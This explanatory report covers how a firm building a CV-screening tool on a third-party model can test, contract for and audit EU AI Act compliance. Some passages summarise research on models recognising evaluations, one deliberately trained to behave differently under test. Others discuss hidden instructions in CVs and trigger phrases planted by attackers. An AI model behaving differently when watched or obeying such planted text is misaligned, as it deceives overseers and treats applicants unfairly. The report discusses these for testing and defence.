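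Some of the scores reflect the limits of the tests. All 12 models scored a perfect 1 for protecting users' privacy because the benchmarks could not detect memorised data in any of them. Other researchers have since extracted most of a novel from closed models. Guldimann and colleagues did not score the suitability of the training data because they had no access to it. When they could not run a benchmark on a closed model, they sometimes used the figure from its developer's own report, and the averages for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus include such figures.

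ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt COMPL-AI on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. According to the *COMPL-AI* page, they are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy or may have leaked into training data, and they plan to cover the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter. Scores from the old and new versions are not directly comparable. The new version still lists the same two fairness benchmarks.

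*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) looked for gaps in benchmark coverage by comparing 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the model capabilities and tendencies that matter for systemic risk. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) instead examines how well language models can judge whether an AI system complies with the Act.

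### When the firm's own tests are better evidence

Despite the gaps in upstream information, the software firm may be able to say a lot about whether its tool meets the duties that concern the finished tool's performance. M4's provider tested M4 without the firm's prompt, its scoring code or its customers' job descriptions. The firm can test all of these together with the model. Article 15 is about how this combined system performs, and the instructions for use under Article 13 have to describe that performance.

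Even full access to the training data would not replace these tests. Guldimann and colleagues point out that examining data alone often fails to reveal unfair effects. M4's training data might associate engineering with men, but later training or the firm's prompt could weaken or strengthen the effect.

Research on hiring also supports testing in context, because the direction of a bias is hard to predict. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models did not reliably abstain from choosing between equally qualified candidates. The models selected people from different demographic groups at different rates, and occasionally favoured historically marginalised groups. A general finding about whether M4 is biased against women would therefore be a poor guide to how a particular tool ranks applicants for a particular job. *Evaluating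 the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) takes a more direct approach, comparing several language models with a commercial hiring model on real CVs for accuracy and adverse impact on different groups.

Deciding which scores are correct is harder. Castleman and colleagues note the lack of a large collection of CVs whose true ranking is known and which developers have not already used for training. The firm's recruiters can rate its 2,000 CVs, but if they undervalue foreign degrees, a tool that does the same will look accurate. The firm can partly avoid this by making pairs in which the better candidate is obvious. It could copy a nurse's CV, delete the nursing licence that the job requires from the copy, and check that the tool scores the original higher.

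### Is it the documented model?

A test result applies to whichever model produced the answers. The firm asks for M4-June by name and has a documentation form for it, but doesn't receive the evidence of authenticity that goes to the authorities. The company running the service might use a cheaper model for some requests. It might also use a quantised version of M4-June, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and computation, and can give different answers.

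Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a statistical question in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted reference and to the service under test, collects several replies from each, and counts how often two replies have the same token or character in the same position. If both sets of replies come from the same model, a reply from one set should resemble replies from the other set about as much as it resembles those from its own. The test combines the average similarities into a distance:

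distance = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the service's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

The tester can check whether the distance between the two sets of replies is larger than chance would produce by shuffling replies between the sets many times and recalculating it each time. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation, but it was much weaker when the change in precision was small. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those from Meta's published weights, and each check cost less than a dollar.

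A company that substitutes another model on only a tenth of requests is harder to catch. Honest companies also run the same model with different settings and hidden instructions, and a tester who allows for these differences may miss substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that calculates how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. The test adjusts for shifts that affect all the replies, then counts the replies that are still anomalous. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate on 26 honest services never exceeded 6.9%.

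The hardest substitute to detect was an older release of the same model, which the test caught 33% of the time in one setting and never in another. In comparable trials, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and of a rank-based test had no power against 10% substitution. According to *DiFR* (2025), the rank-based test compares each reply from the service with about 100 from a local copy of the model. Quantisation can be just as hard to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), no method reliably detected 8-bit versions of two of the three models tested.

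The software firm can't use API-TAIL or the rank-based test on M4, because both require running a copy of the advertised model. For a closed model, the best available reference is the developer's own service, which is enough to check a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined three unofficial services that sold access to well-known models. They sent each service a set of questions and matched the replies to a library of known models. Of 24 model offerings, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. On two of the three services, for example, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

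Such a match is strong evidence but not proof. In a trial where Zhang, Jiang and colleagues knew whether a model had been substituted, their matching method missed 5% of substitutions and had a false-alarm rate of 3%, compared with 18.7% and 4.7% for Model Equality Testing. An ordinary benchmark could easily miss a substitution. On one set of difficult science questions, the small model that seemed to have replaced GPT-4o-mini scored 42.9%, while the real one scored 44.6%.

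*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes another test of resellers, called IRIS. The tester prompts the service for random numbers or strings, because each model's answers are biased in a distinctive way. For pairs of models that were different enough to test, IRIS detected on average 85% of cases in which a service used a different model for 30% of requests, with 1.7% false alarms. But it also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies that offered the same model, because they used different precision or software. A positive result can therefore indicate a technical difference rather than fraud.

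None of these methods can show that the developer's own service runs the model described in the documentation. If M4's provider had used a quantised version of M4-June since the first day, the firm would have no unquantised version to compare it with and would treat the quantised version as the original in every later test.

### Silent updates

A firm can check whether a model has changed, even if it uses a pinned version that the provider is supposed to keep fixed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheap test. The tester sends the single letter "x" many times and records the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compares their averages over time. It can detect a single step of further training.

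Hourly monitoring of 189 services for more than four months found 37 suspected changes. All but three were in open-weight models, so a customer who uses an open model through a hosting company does not necessarily get a stable one. No changes were found in OpenAI's 19 services, which is some evidence that pinned versions can remain stable. Of four companies asked about suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details.

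The test works only if the interface reveals probabilities, and just 23% of the services that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, B3IT, that needs only the text of the replies. It searches for prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, even at the setting that makes the model's replies least random. A tiny change in the weights can then make the model always choose the same token.

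Suppose the firm has five such prompts and sends each one three times. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a one-in-four chance of giving the same token all three times for any one prompt. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is (1/4)^5, or about 0.1%, so a firm that saw this result would have good reason to suspect a change.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

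| Test | Reference | Replies needed from the service | Result | Can the firm use it on M4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Any source of trusted replies | About 250 | Median power of 77.4% | Yes, to check a reseller or compare with earlier replies |
| *API-TAIL* | The model's weights | 200 | Power of at least 69% against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings | No |
| IRIS | A trusted service | Set by a pilot study | Average power of 85% against 30% substitution | Yes, to check a reseller |
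| Log-probability tracking | The same service earlier | 10, of one token each | AUC of 0.92 | Only if the interface reveals probabilities |
| B3IT | The same service earlier | 15, of one token each | AUC of 0.90 | Probably, if it can find suitable prompts |

Pinning a version does not protect the firm from faults elsewhere in the service. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

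The firm already runs fifty CVs every night. It could add a few prompts of the kind B3IT uses, or CVs whose scores waver between 6 and 7, and rerun all 2,000 CVs whenever the results for these change. The full rerun would show whether the change detected in the nightly results mattered for applicants. If a contract required the provider to announce changes, the firm could also use the results to question any unannounced change.

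### What the tests can miss

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare triggers, such as an odd phrase that an attacker has taught M4 to reward. If one real CV in 100,000 contains the phrase, a random sample of 3,000 CVs has about a 3% chance of including it. The 0.1% bound also gives little reassurance if someone knows the phrase, because they can add it to as many CVs as they like. Testers with deeper access could look for signs of manipulation in the weights or the training records.

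A model may also recognise that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models hundreds of transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Their AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than those companies' older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it studied also distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activity. A customer with only black-box access cannot see that activity.

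The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies. Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models that mention being in a test change their behaviour little as a result. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

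The risk is probably smaller for the CV-screening tool than for tests of dangerous behaviour, because the firm can send its test CVs through the same software and prompt as real ones. It should still avoid cues that reveal the test. A CV that begins "Arab female software engineer" looks less natural than one that conveys the same information through a name and a list of languages. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memory of well-known benchmarks as another cue, so published tests are probably among the easiest to recognise.

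The questions in published tests may also have been in the training data (contamination), and neither membership inference nor developers' disclosures can usually rule this out. Unpublished CVs avoid the problem at first, but every test sends them to M4's provider, and the firm has only the provider's word that it won't train on them. The firm could keep several hundred CVs in reserve and use a fresh batch for each new version of the model.

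Providers can make testing harder, intentionally or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues were using. Those requests still worked on OpenAI's own interface. A provider could also recognise monitoring requests and use an old version of the model to answer only those. The researchers think this would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation if anyone found out.

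Terms of service can also restrict testing. A ban on attempts to bypass safeguards might stop the firm from checking whether an applicant could get full marks from M4 by hiding an instruction in a CV, though it would not stop the firm from scoring ordinary CVs. Hidden instructions are one of the attacks a recruitment tool is most likely to face. Before running that test, the firm should check the terms and, if necessary, get the provider's written permission.

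## Contracts, warranties and the duty to cooperate

The software firm could ask the model provider for many contract terms, including permission to test M4 with hidden instructions, access to the provider's bias test results, advance notice of changes, and compensation if the documentation turns out to be wrong. From December 2027, the Act will require the two companies to agree on some of these terms in writing.

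### What Article 25 requires

Article 25 contains two rules on cooperation, and the Digital Omnibus amended both. Paragraph 2 applies when an AI system gets a new provider, for example because an employer turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool. Paragraph 4 applies to companies that supply part of a high-risk system.

Under paragraph 2, the original provider must cooperate closely with the new one. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, specifies what this includes where relevant:

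- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's obligations in Article 16;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

*The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bristows, concludes that downstream companies now have a clearer legal basis for requesting information and access. But the chatbot company has to disclose only the failures it knows about. If it has never checked how its product treats foreign degrees, it has nothing to report, and paragraph 2 does not require it to check. The Act doesn't define "targeted" access. An employer could reasonably ask for a test account and permission to send adversarial CVs, but probably not for the weights.

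The original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a statement could have all the duties of a provider without any right to the original provider's help.

Paragraph 4 matters more to the software firm. It requires the firm and its supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. The original text listed AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The amended text adds AI models, so M4's provider can't argue that the paragraph doesn't cover them.

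Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The developers of an open model may therefore be exempt from giving downstream providers documentation under Article 53 and still fall under Article 25(4). A firm can download such a model without contacting its developers, and the Act does not explain who would then sign the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

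The Omnibus also added both paragraphs to the list of duties in Article 99(4), which carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Paragraph 4 applies to both parties, so if M4's provider refused to sign and the software firm used M4 anyway, the firm could be in breach too.

The Act leaves the content of the agreement largely to the companies. Schnurr suggests that a supplier should provide at least all the information relevant to compliance that the firm can't reasonably obtain itself. In return, the firm should tie each request to a specific obligation, and it should be able to ask for more when an input has more influence on the system's risks. M4 has a large influence because it writes the reply that becomes the applicant's score. Even so, "Send us everything about your training data" would probably be too broad, whereas "Did your bias tests cover employment, and what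 did they find?" relates directly to risk management under Article 9.

### Direct agreements or a chain

The software firm may have no contract with M4's provider. Many companies buy access to models through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, which host models from several developers. If the firm did this, it would have a contract with the cloud company, which would have its own contract with M4's provider.

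Schnurr compares two ways of getting information through such a supply chain. Under the direct approach, the firm makes an agreement with every supplier, including those it doesn't buy from directly. Under the chain approach, each company makes an agreement only with its own suppliers and passes on what it learns.

The difference grows quickly with the number of suppliers. Suppose 100 recruitment software firms use the same AI agent platform, which relies on seven other companies for models, data and web search. Direct agreements would require 800 contracts, because each firm needs one with the platform and one with each of the seven suppliers. The chain approach would require 107, with 100 between the firms and the platform and seven between the platform and its suppliers. Some direct agreements would also be impossible in practice. An agent may choose a web service at runtime, so the firm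 does not know in advance which service the agent will use, and the service's provider does not know that it is contributing to a hiring decision.

The Act's wording gives some support to each approach. Paragraph 4 mentions only agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers, which suggests direct agreements. But Recital 88 refers to inputs that the provider itself incorporates into the system, which suggests that the duty covers only immediate suppliers. Schnurr favours a chain of agreements because it builds on contracts that already exist.

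The main weakness of the chain is that paragraph 4 does not clearly oblige M4's provider to tell the cloud company anything. The cloud company can pass on only what its own contract entitles it to receive and disclose. The chain may also be too slow. If the firm's nightly test shows that scores for foreign degrees have collapsed, it needs an answer within hours, but a question that passes through two support departments may take weeks. Schnurr acknowledges that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when the firm needs it most, and calls for official guidance on how duties should pass up the chain. The firm could reduce the problem by using the chain for routine documents and negotiating a named contact at the model provider for incidents.

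An agreement also needs to oblige the supplier to report some things unprompted, particularly updates and newly discovered risks. The firm can ask for bias results because it knows that such tests might exist, but it won't know to ask about a filter change it has never heard of.

Some information, such as details of an unpatched vulnerability, may be too sensitive to share with customers. Schnurr suggests that the supplier could show it to an authority or a trusted third party instead. Paragraph 4 provides no separate legal basis for this, because the supplier owes its duty to the provider of the high-risk system. The companies could agree by contract to use a third party, but showing the information to an authority instead of the provider would need at least official guidance.

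### Can a supplier rule out high-risk use?

M4's provider could try to avoid the question by prohibiting customers, in its terms, from using the model in high-risk AI systems. Schnurr argues that suppliers should be able to do this. Otherwise, a company that sells a general service might acquire duties because of a customer it knows nothing about, and some suppliers might withdraw useful products from fields such as medicine. On this view, paragraph 4 applies only if the supplier has contracted directly with the firm about the high-risk system.

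Under the proposal, a supplier could not rely on the exclusion if it already had such a contract and had marketed its product for high-risk uses, or if it otherwise knew about the use and had accepted it.

Even so, a model provider could use the exclusion to opt out. It could forbid high-risk use in its standard terms, keep selling to thousands of software companies, and avoid learning what they build. Companies that ignored the ban would get no help with compliance, though they would need information the most. They would also be in breach of contract, so they would be the least likely to reveal themselves.

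The text of the Act also counts against the proposal. Paragraph 2 expressly releases an original provider that has ruled out high-risk use, but paragraph 4 has no such exception. Schnurr notes this difference, but wrote before the Omnibus became law. In July 2026 the legislators replaced the relevant text of both paragraphs and again put the exception only in paragraph 2, which makes it harder to argue that they meant it to apply to both. A supplier may refuse to sell to recruitment companies, but it is less clear that a line in its terms ends its duties to a company it still serves.

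Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft provided support or input for the series in which the analysis appeared. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models, so it would benefit from a right to exclude high-risk use. CERRE states that the companies bear no responsibility for the paper's contents. The argument about unknowing suppliers has merit regardless of who funded the series. It is strongest for a web search service that an agent calls once, and much weaker for a frontier model provider with a sales team.

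The software firm can protect itself by describing the CV-screening tool to M4's provider in writing before signing the contract. If the provider then accepts the order, it will have difficulty claiming later that it did not know about the tool.

### What standard terms promise

Most customers accept a model provider's standard terms without negotiating. In its Services Agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warrants that the services will conform in all material respects with their documentation. Otherwise, OpenAI supplies them "as is", with no warranty that they are fit for a particular purpose. Customers are solely responsible for evaluating whether the output is accurate and appropriate for their use.

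That warranty may not be much help to a firm worried about training data. The firm would first have to show that "documentation" includes the Model Documentation Form, not just technical instructions for using the service. Even then, the warranty covers how the service performs, and a service can perform as described even if the provider's account of how it filtered its training data is false.

OpenAI's indemnity (a promise to pay for other people's claims) is also narrow. It covers claims that OpenAI's services infringe intellectual property. The *Service terms* (2026) extend this to API customers' use of the output, with exceptions if, for instance, the customer ignored safety features or modified the output. A CV score is unlikely to infringe anyone's copyright, and neither promise covers discrimination.

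OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of the agreement, expressly extended the indemnity to claims about the data used to train the model. The 2025 agreement refers only to "the Services". A customer could argue that this still includes training data, but the wording is no longer explicit.

The customer also gives an indemnity, and this one matters more to the software firm. Under the OpenAI agreement, the customer covers third-party claims related to the applications it builds. If a rejected applicant sued the model provider over the tool's ranking, the software firm could have to pay the provider's costs.

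Each party's total liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The firm therefore has unlimited liability under its promise about its own application, while the provider's liability for an honest mistake in its documentation is capped. Disputes go to binding arbitration.

The terms change fairly often. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks them, lists a newer version in force since January 2026. According to the site's machine-written summary (*OpenAI Business Terms*), the 12-month cap and compulsory arbitration remain.

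Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have a similar structure. Customers in the European Economic Area contract with Anthropic's Irish company. ConductAtlas reports that the terms cap liability at 12 months' fees, except for indemnities, and exclude compensation for lost profits and other consequential losses. It adds that mandatory law in Europe may limit how far these clauses can be enforced.

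Other AI companies seem to promise even less. According to State of AI, an online collection of notes, TermScout and Stanford CodeX found that only 17% of AI contracts warrant that the product matches its documentation, while 88% of vendors cap their liability. These figures are second-hand and date from March 2025, before model providers had any duties under the Act, so they are a rough guide at best.

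### What a public buyer can demand

The terms are very different when the customer writes them. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a working document for public bodies, such as a city council that wants to buy the CV-screening tool. The clauses turn the Act's high-risk requirements into contractual promises, which could bind the software firm before the Act does.

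| Term | OpenAI's standard terms | European Commission's model clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Services match their documentation | System meets the clauses' requirements until the contract ends |
| Disclaimer | Otherwise "as is" | None |
| Indemnity from supplier | Intellectual property claims | Claims over intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights, including claims by supervisors |
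| Liability cap | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | None in the clauses, though the main contract may add one |
| Audit | Copy of a security audit report, once a year | Yearly audit, and another after a substantial modification |
| Changes | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | Updated documentation and a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification |
| High-risk use | Services not for diagnosing or treating illness; customers must follow the law and separate policies | Written for high-risk use |

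The audit clause is the most useful one for checking a supplier's statements. The council may appoint an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff, visit its offices and publish the conclusions. It pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit finds a breach. OpenAI shares audit reports, but these cover its security controls and contain nothing about bias or training data.

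But the council's contract is with the software firm. The council's auditor could visit the firm's offices, read its prompt and repeat its tests, but would find no training data there. The clauses oblige the firm to cooperate, but not the firm's own suppliers. Unless the firm has obtained matching rights from M4's provider, the auditor cannot examine M4 beyond its interface.

The data clauses cause the opposite problem, because they commit the supplier to too much. They define the data sets as all those used to develop the system, and require them to meet much the same quality standards as Article 10. The drafters note that this assumes the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. A software firm that signed without changes could be promising the quality of M4's pre-training data, which it has never seen, and might have to hand that data over on request. The firm should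 use the annex that lets the parties limit the handover, but it also needs to rewrite the promise about quality.

The clauses refer to an annex for the required levels of accuracy, but the annex contains only an instruction to describe them. If a council fills it in vaguely, the supplier has promised only "appropriate" accuracy. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the revised clauses for leaving the article on accuracy almost unchanged, and finds the official commentary unhelpful on how to fit the clauses into a full contract. Sanchez-Graells had earlier warned buyers not to assume that model clauses alone would make a supplier trustworthy.

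Private buyers can borrow from these clauses. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* recommends them as a practical tool for any organisation. The SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) is another template, with separate clauses on a provider's third-party suppliers and on when a customer may suspend the system.

None of these templates is designed for the agreement between the software firm and M4's provider. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for agreements under paragraph 4, and the European Commission's *Recital 90* page describes these terms as a way to facilitate cooperation. In June 2026, Schnurr was still proposing what they should contain. Such terms could help smaller firms considerably, because a request for official standard wording is harder to dismiss than a clause drafted by one customer's lawyer. But a large model provider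 could decline to use them.

### Why a warranty is weak evidence

The software firm is already 80% confident that M4's provider meets its obligations under the Act. If the provider signs a warranty to that effect, how much more confident should the firm be?

That depends on how often a non-compliant provider would have signed the same warranty. Assume for now that every compliant provider would sign. If *q* is the share of non-compliant providers that would also sign, then:

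probability of compliance after signature = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × *q*)

If non-compliant providers would sign 90% of the time, a provider that signs has a 0.80 / 0.98, or about 82%, chance of being compliant, so the signature is almost no evidence of compliance. If fear of detection reduced *q* to 20%, the chance would be 0.80 / 0.84, or about 95%. The warranty's wording is the same in both cases, and only the provider's reasons for signing differ.

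A rough calculation suggests why *q* might be high under standard terms. Suppose the contract is worth €40,000 a year to the provider, and a false warranty could cost the firm €500,000. If the firm has a 5% chance of discovering the truth and the provider's liability is capped at a year's fees, the expected cost of signing falsely is 5% of €40,000, or €2,000. Removing the cap raises it to €25,000, which is still less than the contract is worth. If the chance of discovery also rose to 30%, the expected cost would be €150,000, and a provider that knew its statement was false would do better to refuse to sign. The calculation ignores reputational damage and possible fines, but these also depend on someone discovering the truth.

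Fear of detection does not deter a provider from signing a warranty if it believes it complies. Suppose half of the non-compliant providers don't know about their problem and always sign, while the other half sign 20% of the time. Then *q* is 60%, and the firm's confidence rises only to 87%. Such mistaken belief may be common with training data, because the lawyer who approves the warranty is unlikely to have checked whether a filter ran on every file.

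Compliant providers may also refuse to sign, because a careful lawyer sees no reason to accept the risk. If 60% of compliant providers and 90% of non-compliant ones would sign, a signature should reduce the firm's confidence that a provider is compliant from 80% to about 73%, so the provider most willing to sign is not necessarily the safest choice.

A warranty is more informative if the customer can test it. "The provider complies with all applicable laws" is almost impossible for a customer to check. OpenAI's promise not to use business customers' content to improve its services without their agreement is much more specific. A customer could test a promise like that by planting random reference numbers in its CVs.

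Passing a warranty down the chain adds no evidence of compliance. The software firm may promise the employer that M4 is compliant because M4's provider promised the same to the firm. This gives the employer another company to sue, but both promises rest on what M4's provider believes about its own model.

### Who pays when an assurance is false

Suppose M4's provider assured the firm that M4-June showed no significant difference between men and women, and the firm relied on this instead of testing enough CVs. The assurance was wrong because the provider's engineers had tested a different version. Over a year, the tool unfairly ranked hundreds of women too low, and the employer paid €500,000 in compensation.

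The applicants would usually claim against the employer, which made the hiring decisions. Under EU equality law, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none, which is difficult if it can't explain the ranking.

The employer would then claim against the software firm under their contract. If the firm had promised a non-discriminatory tool, it might owe the whole €500,000. It could claim in turn against M4's provider, but under terms like OpenAI's it would recover at most the €40,000 it had paid that year. The provider could also argue that the loss was indirect, in which case the firm might recover nothing. The firm would be left owing at least €460,000, and if that bankrupted it, the employer would bear most of the loss.

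The cap would not apply if the provider had lied. But the firm would have to prove the lie to an arbitrator, using records the provider holds. Arbitration is also usually private, so the provider's other customers might never hear about the false assurance.

### Product liability

People injured by a product don't need a contract to claim compensation. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

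The Directive would not help the rejected applicants, because discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for professional purposes. An applicant who developed a recognised illness might have a claim, but would still have to show that a defect in the tool caused the illness.

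The Directive matters much more for a product such as a medical triage tool. If a tool built on M4 tells a patient with a heart attack to wait until morning, the patient can claim against the company that made the tool. The patient can also claim against M4's provider if M4 was a defective component that made the tool defective. If both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount.

Normally, the patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. With a closed model, much of the evidence is on the developer's computers. Under the Directive, a patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

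Second, the court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure and the patient shows that whatever is still unproved is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

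Secrecy can therefore count against the company that relies on it. But the toolmaker can disclose only the evidence it has, which doesn't include records of M4's training. So the patient has good reason to include M4's provider in the claim, and the toolmaker has good reason to secure access to those records in its contract. M4's provider may have a defence if the fault lay in the tool's design, for example in the toolmaker's prompt.

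A contract cannot limit the companies' liability to the injured person, but it can generally determine which of them bears the cost. If the toolmaker had agreed to a broad indemnity covering its own application, M4's provider could pay the patient and then claim the money from the toolmaker, unless national law prevented it.

### Why an indemnity does not discharge a duty

An indemnity can move a loss from one company to another, but it doesn't move the duties in the Act, which belong to whoever has the relevant role. If an authority asks the software firm for technical documentation and the firm has none for the model, M4's promise to pay doesn't satisfy the request. The authority could still order the firm to correct the tool or take it off the market.

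Even a broad indemnity may not cover a fine under the AI Act. The indemnity in the European Commission's model contractual clauses covers claims by supervisors, but only those over intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights, so it does not clearly cover a fine for failing to manage risks under Article 9. A promise to pay another company's fine may also be unenforceable under national law, particularly if that company broke the law knowingly.

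An indemnity can even leave the firm without a product. If OpenAI reasonably expects an infringement claim and can't practicably fix the problem, it may end the agreement and refund any unused prepayment. The firm would then have to find another model, repeat its tests and update its documentation while its customers waited.

The contract can help with compliance when it gives the firm information it can use. For M4, the software firm might propose these clauses:

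| Clause | What the firm gains | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of all employment-related bias tests | Evidence for risk management | That the provider disclosed every test |
| Thirty days' notice of changes to weights, filters or hidden instructions | Time to rerun its 2,000 CVs | That the provider announces every change, though nightly tests may reveal some |
| A version identifier with each reply, and logs after an incident | A link between a score and a model version | That the identifier and logs are accurate |
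| Warnings about faults other customers report | Earlier corrective action | That the provider recognises similar faults |
| Permission to test hidden instructions and other attacks | Its own evidence on cybersecurity | Nothing about the permission itself, though M4 may later change |
| A higher liability cap for false statements about data and testing | More compensation, and more reason for the provider to check before signing | That the statements are true |

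The firm should word the permission to test precisely, because under the OpenAI agreement a customer that bypasses protective measures loses its protection against claims for indirect losses. The permission should name the accounts the firm will use, the kinds of attack it will try and the dates.

M4's provider agrees to the tests, to incident warnings and to 30 days' notice of new weights. It refuses to give advance notice of filter changes, because it sometimes has to block a new attack within hours, but offers to report them within two days. It will not raise the liability cap. It refuses to send its bias tests to customers, some of which compete with it, but will show them to an outside auditor who agrees to keep them confidential.

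## Audits by independent evaluators

An outside auditor who saw the provider's bias tests would have evidence the software firm can't obtain by testing M4. How much this helps the firm depends on what the auditor may examine, who pays the auditor, and how much of the findings the firm may read.

### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

Until early 2024, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access, in which auditors send inputs and read outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the first full case that this is not enough. They contrast it with white-box access, which lets auditors examine the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company developed and uses the model. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors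 can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this could add for the CV-screening tool | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Run test sets and try attacks | Scores for comparable men and women | Causes, rare triggers, training data |
| Internal states and fine-tuning, without copying the weights | Search systematically for failures, study the model's internal activity, train it further | Phrases that raise any CV's score; signs that M4 infers gender after someone removes the name | Training data, the provider's own test results |
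| A copy of the weights | The same, on the auditor's own machines | A fixed copy for later comparison | Training data, the provider's own test results |
| Company records and staff | Examine data, code and unpublished tests; interview engineers | The number of CVs in the training data; bias tests the provider never mentioned | How M4 behaves, unless the auditor can also query it |

Access to a model's internals helps most with rare failures. For example, if an attacker taught M4 to reward an odd phrase of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible phrases. An auditor with white-box access can calculate gradients, which show how the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. They can use these to pick a few hundred promising replacement words, test those, and repeat. This may still miss the phrase, but it is far more efficient than guessing.

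Fine-tuning can expose abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. For example, M4 might refuse to guess an applicant's ethnicity from a CV. If it guesses accurately after a little further training to remove the refusals, it probably had the ability already. The auditor would still have to find out whether M4 uses such inferences when it scores applicants.

Casper and colleagues add that a black-box auditor can't study a model's components separately. When the software firm's nightly scores for foreign degrees collapsed, the firm could not tell whether the weights or a filter had changed. An auditor with deeper access could switch the filter off and run the same CVs again. A developer that knows the black-box tests in advance can also correct the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

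*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Such access works for any type of model, shows how the system would behave in practice, and carries less risk of leaks than deeper access.

The two papers are compatible. Even in Casper and colleagues' scheme, an auditor with only outside-the-box access cannot run any tests that involve querying the model. An auditor who read all of M4's records but never sent it a CV would learn a great deal about how the provider made it, but would have no first-hand evidence of what it does. The right level of access depends on the claim being checked. To check whether the finished tool treats men and women alike, an auditor mainly needs good test CVs. To check whether the provider removed "most"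 CVs from its user data, the auditor needs the data, or at least the filter's code and logs.

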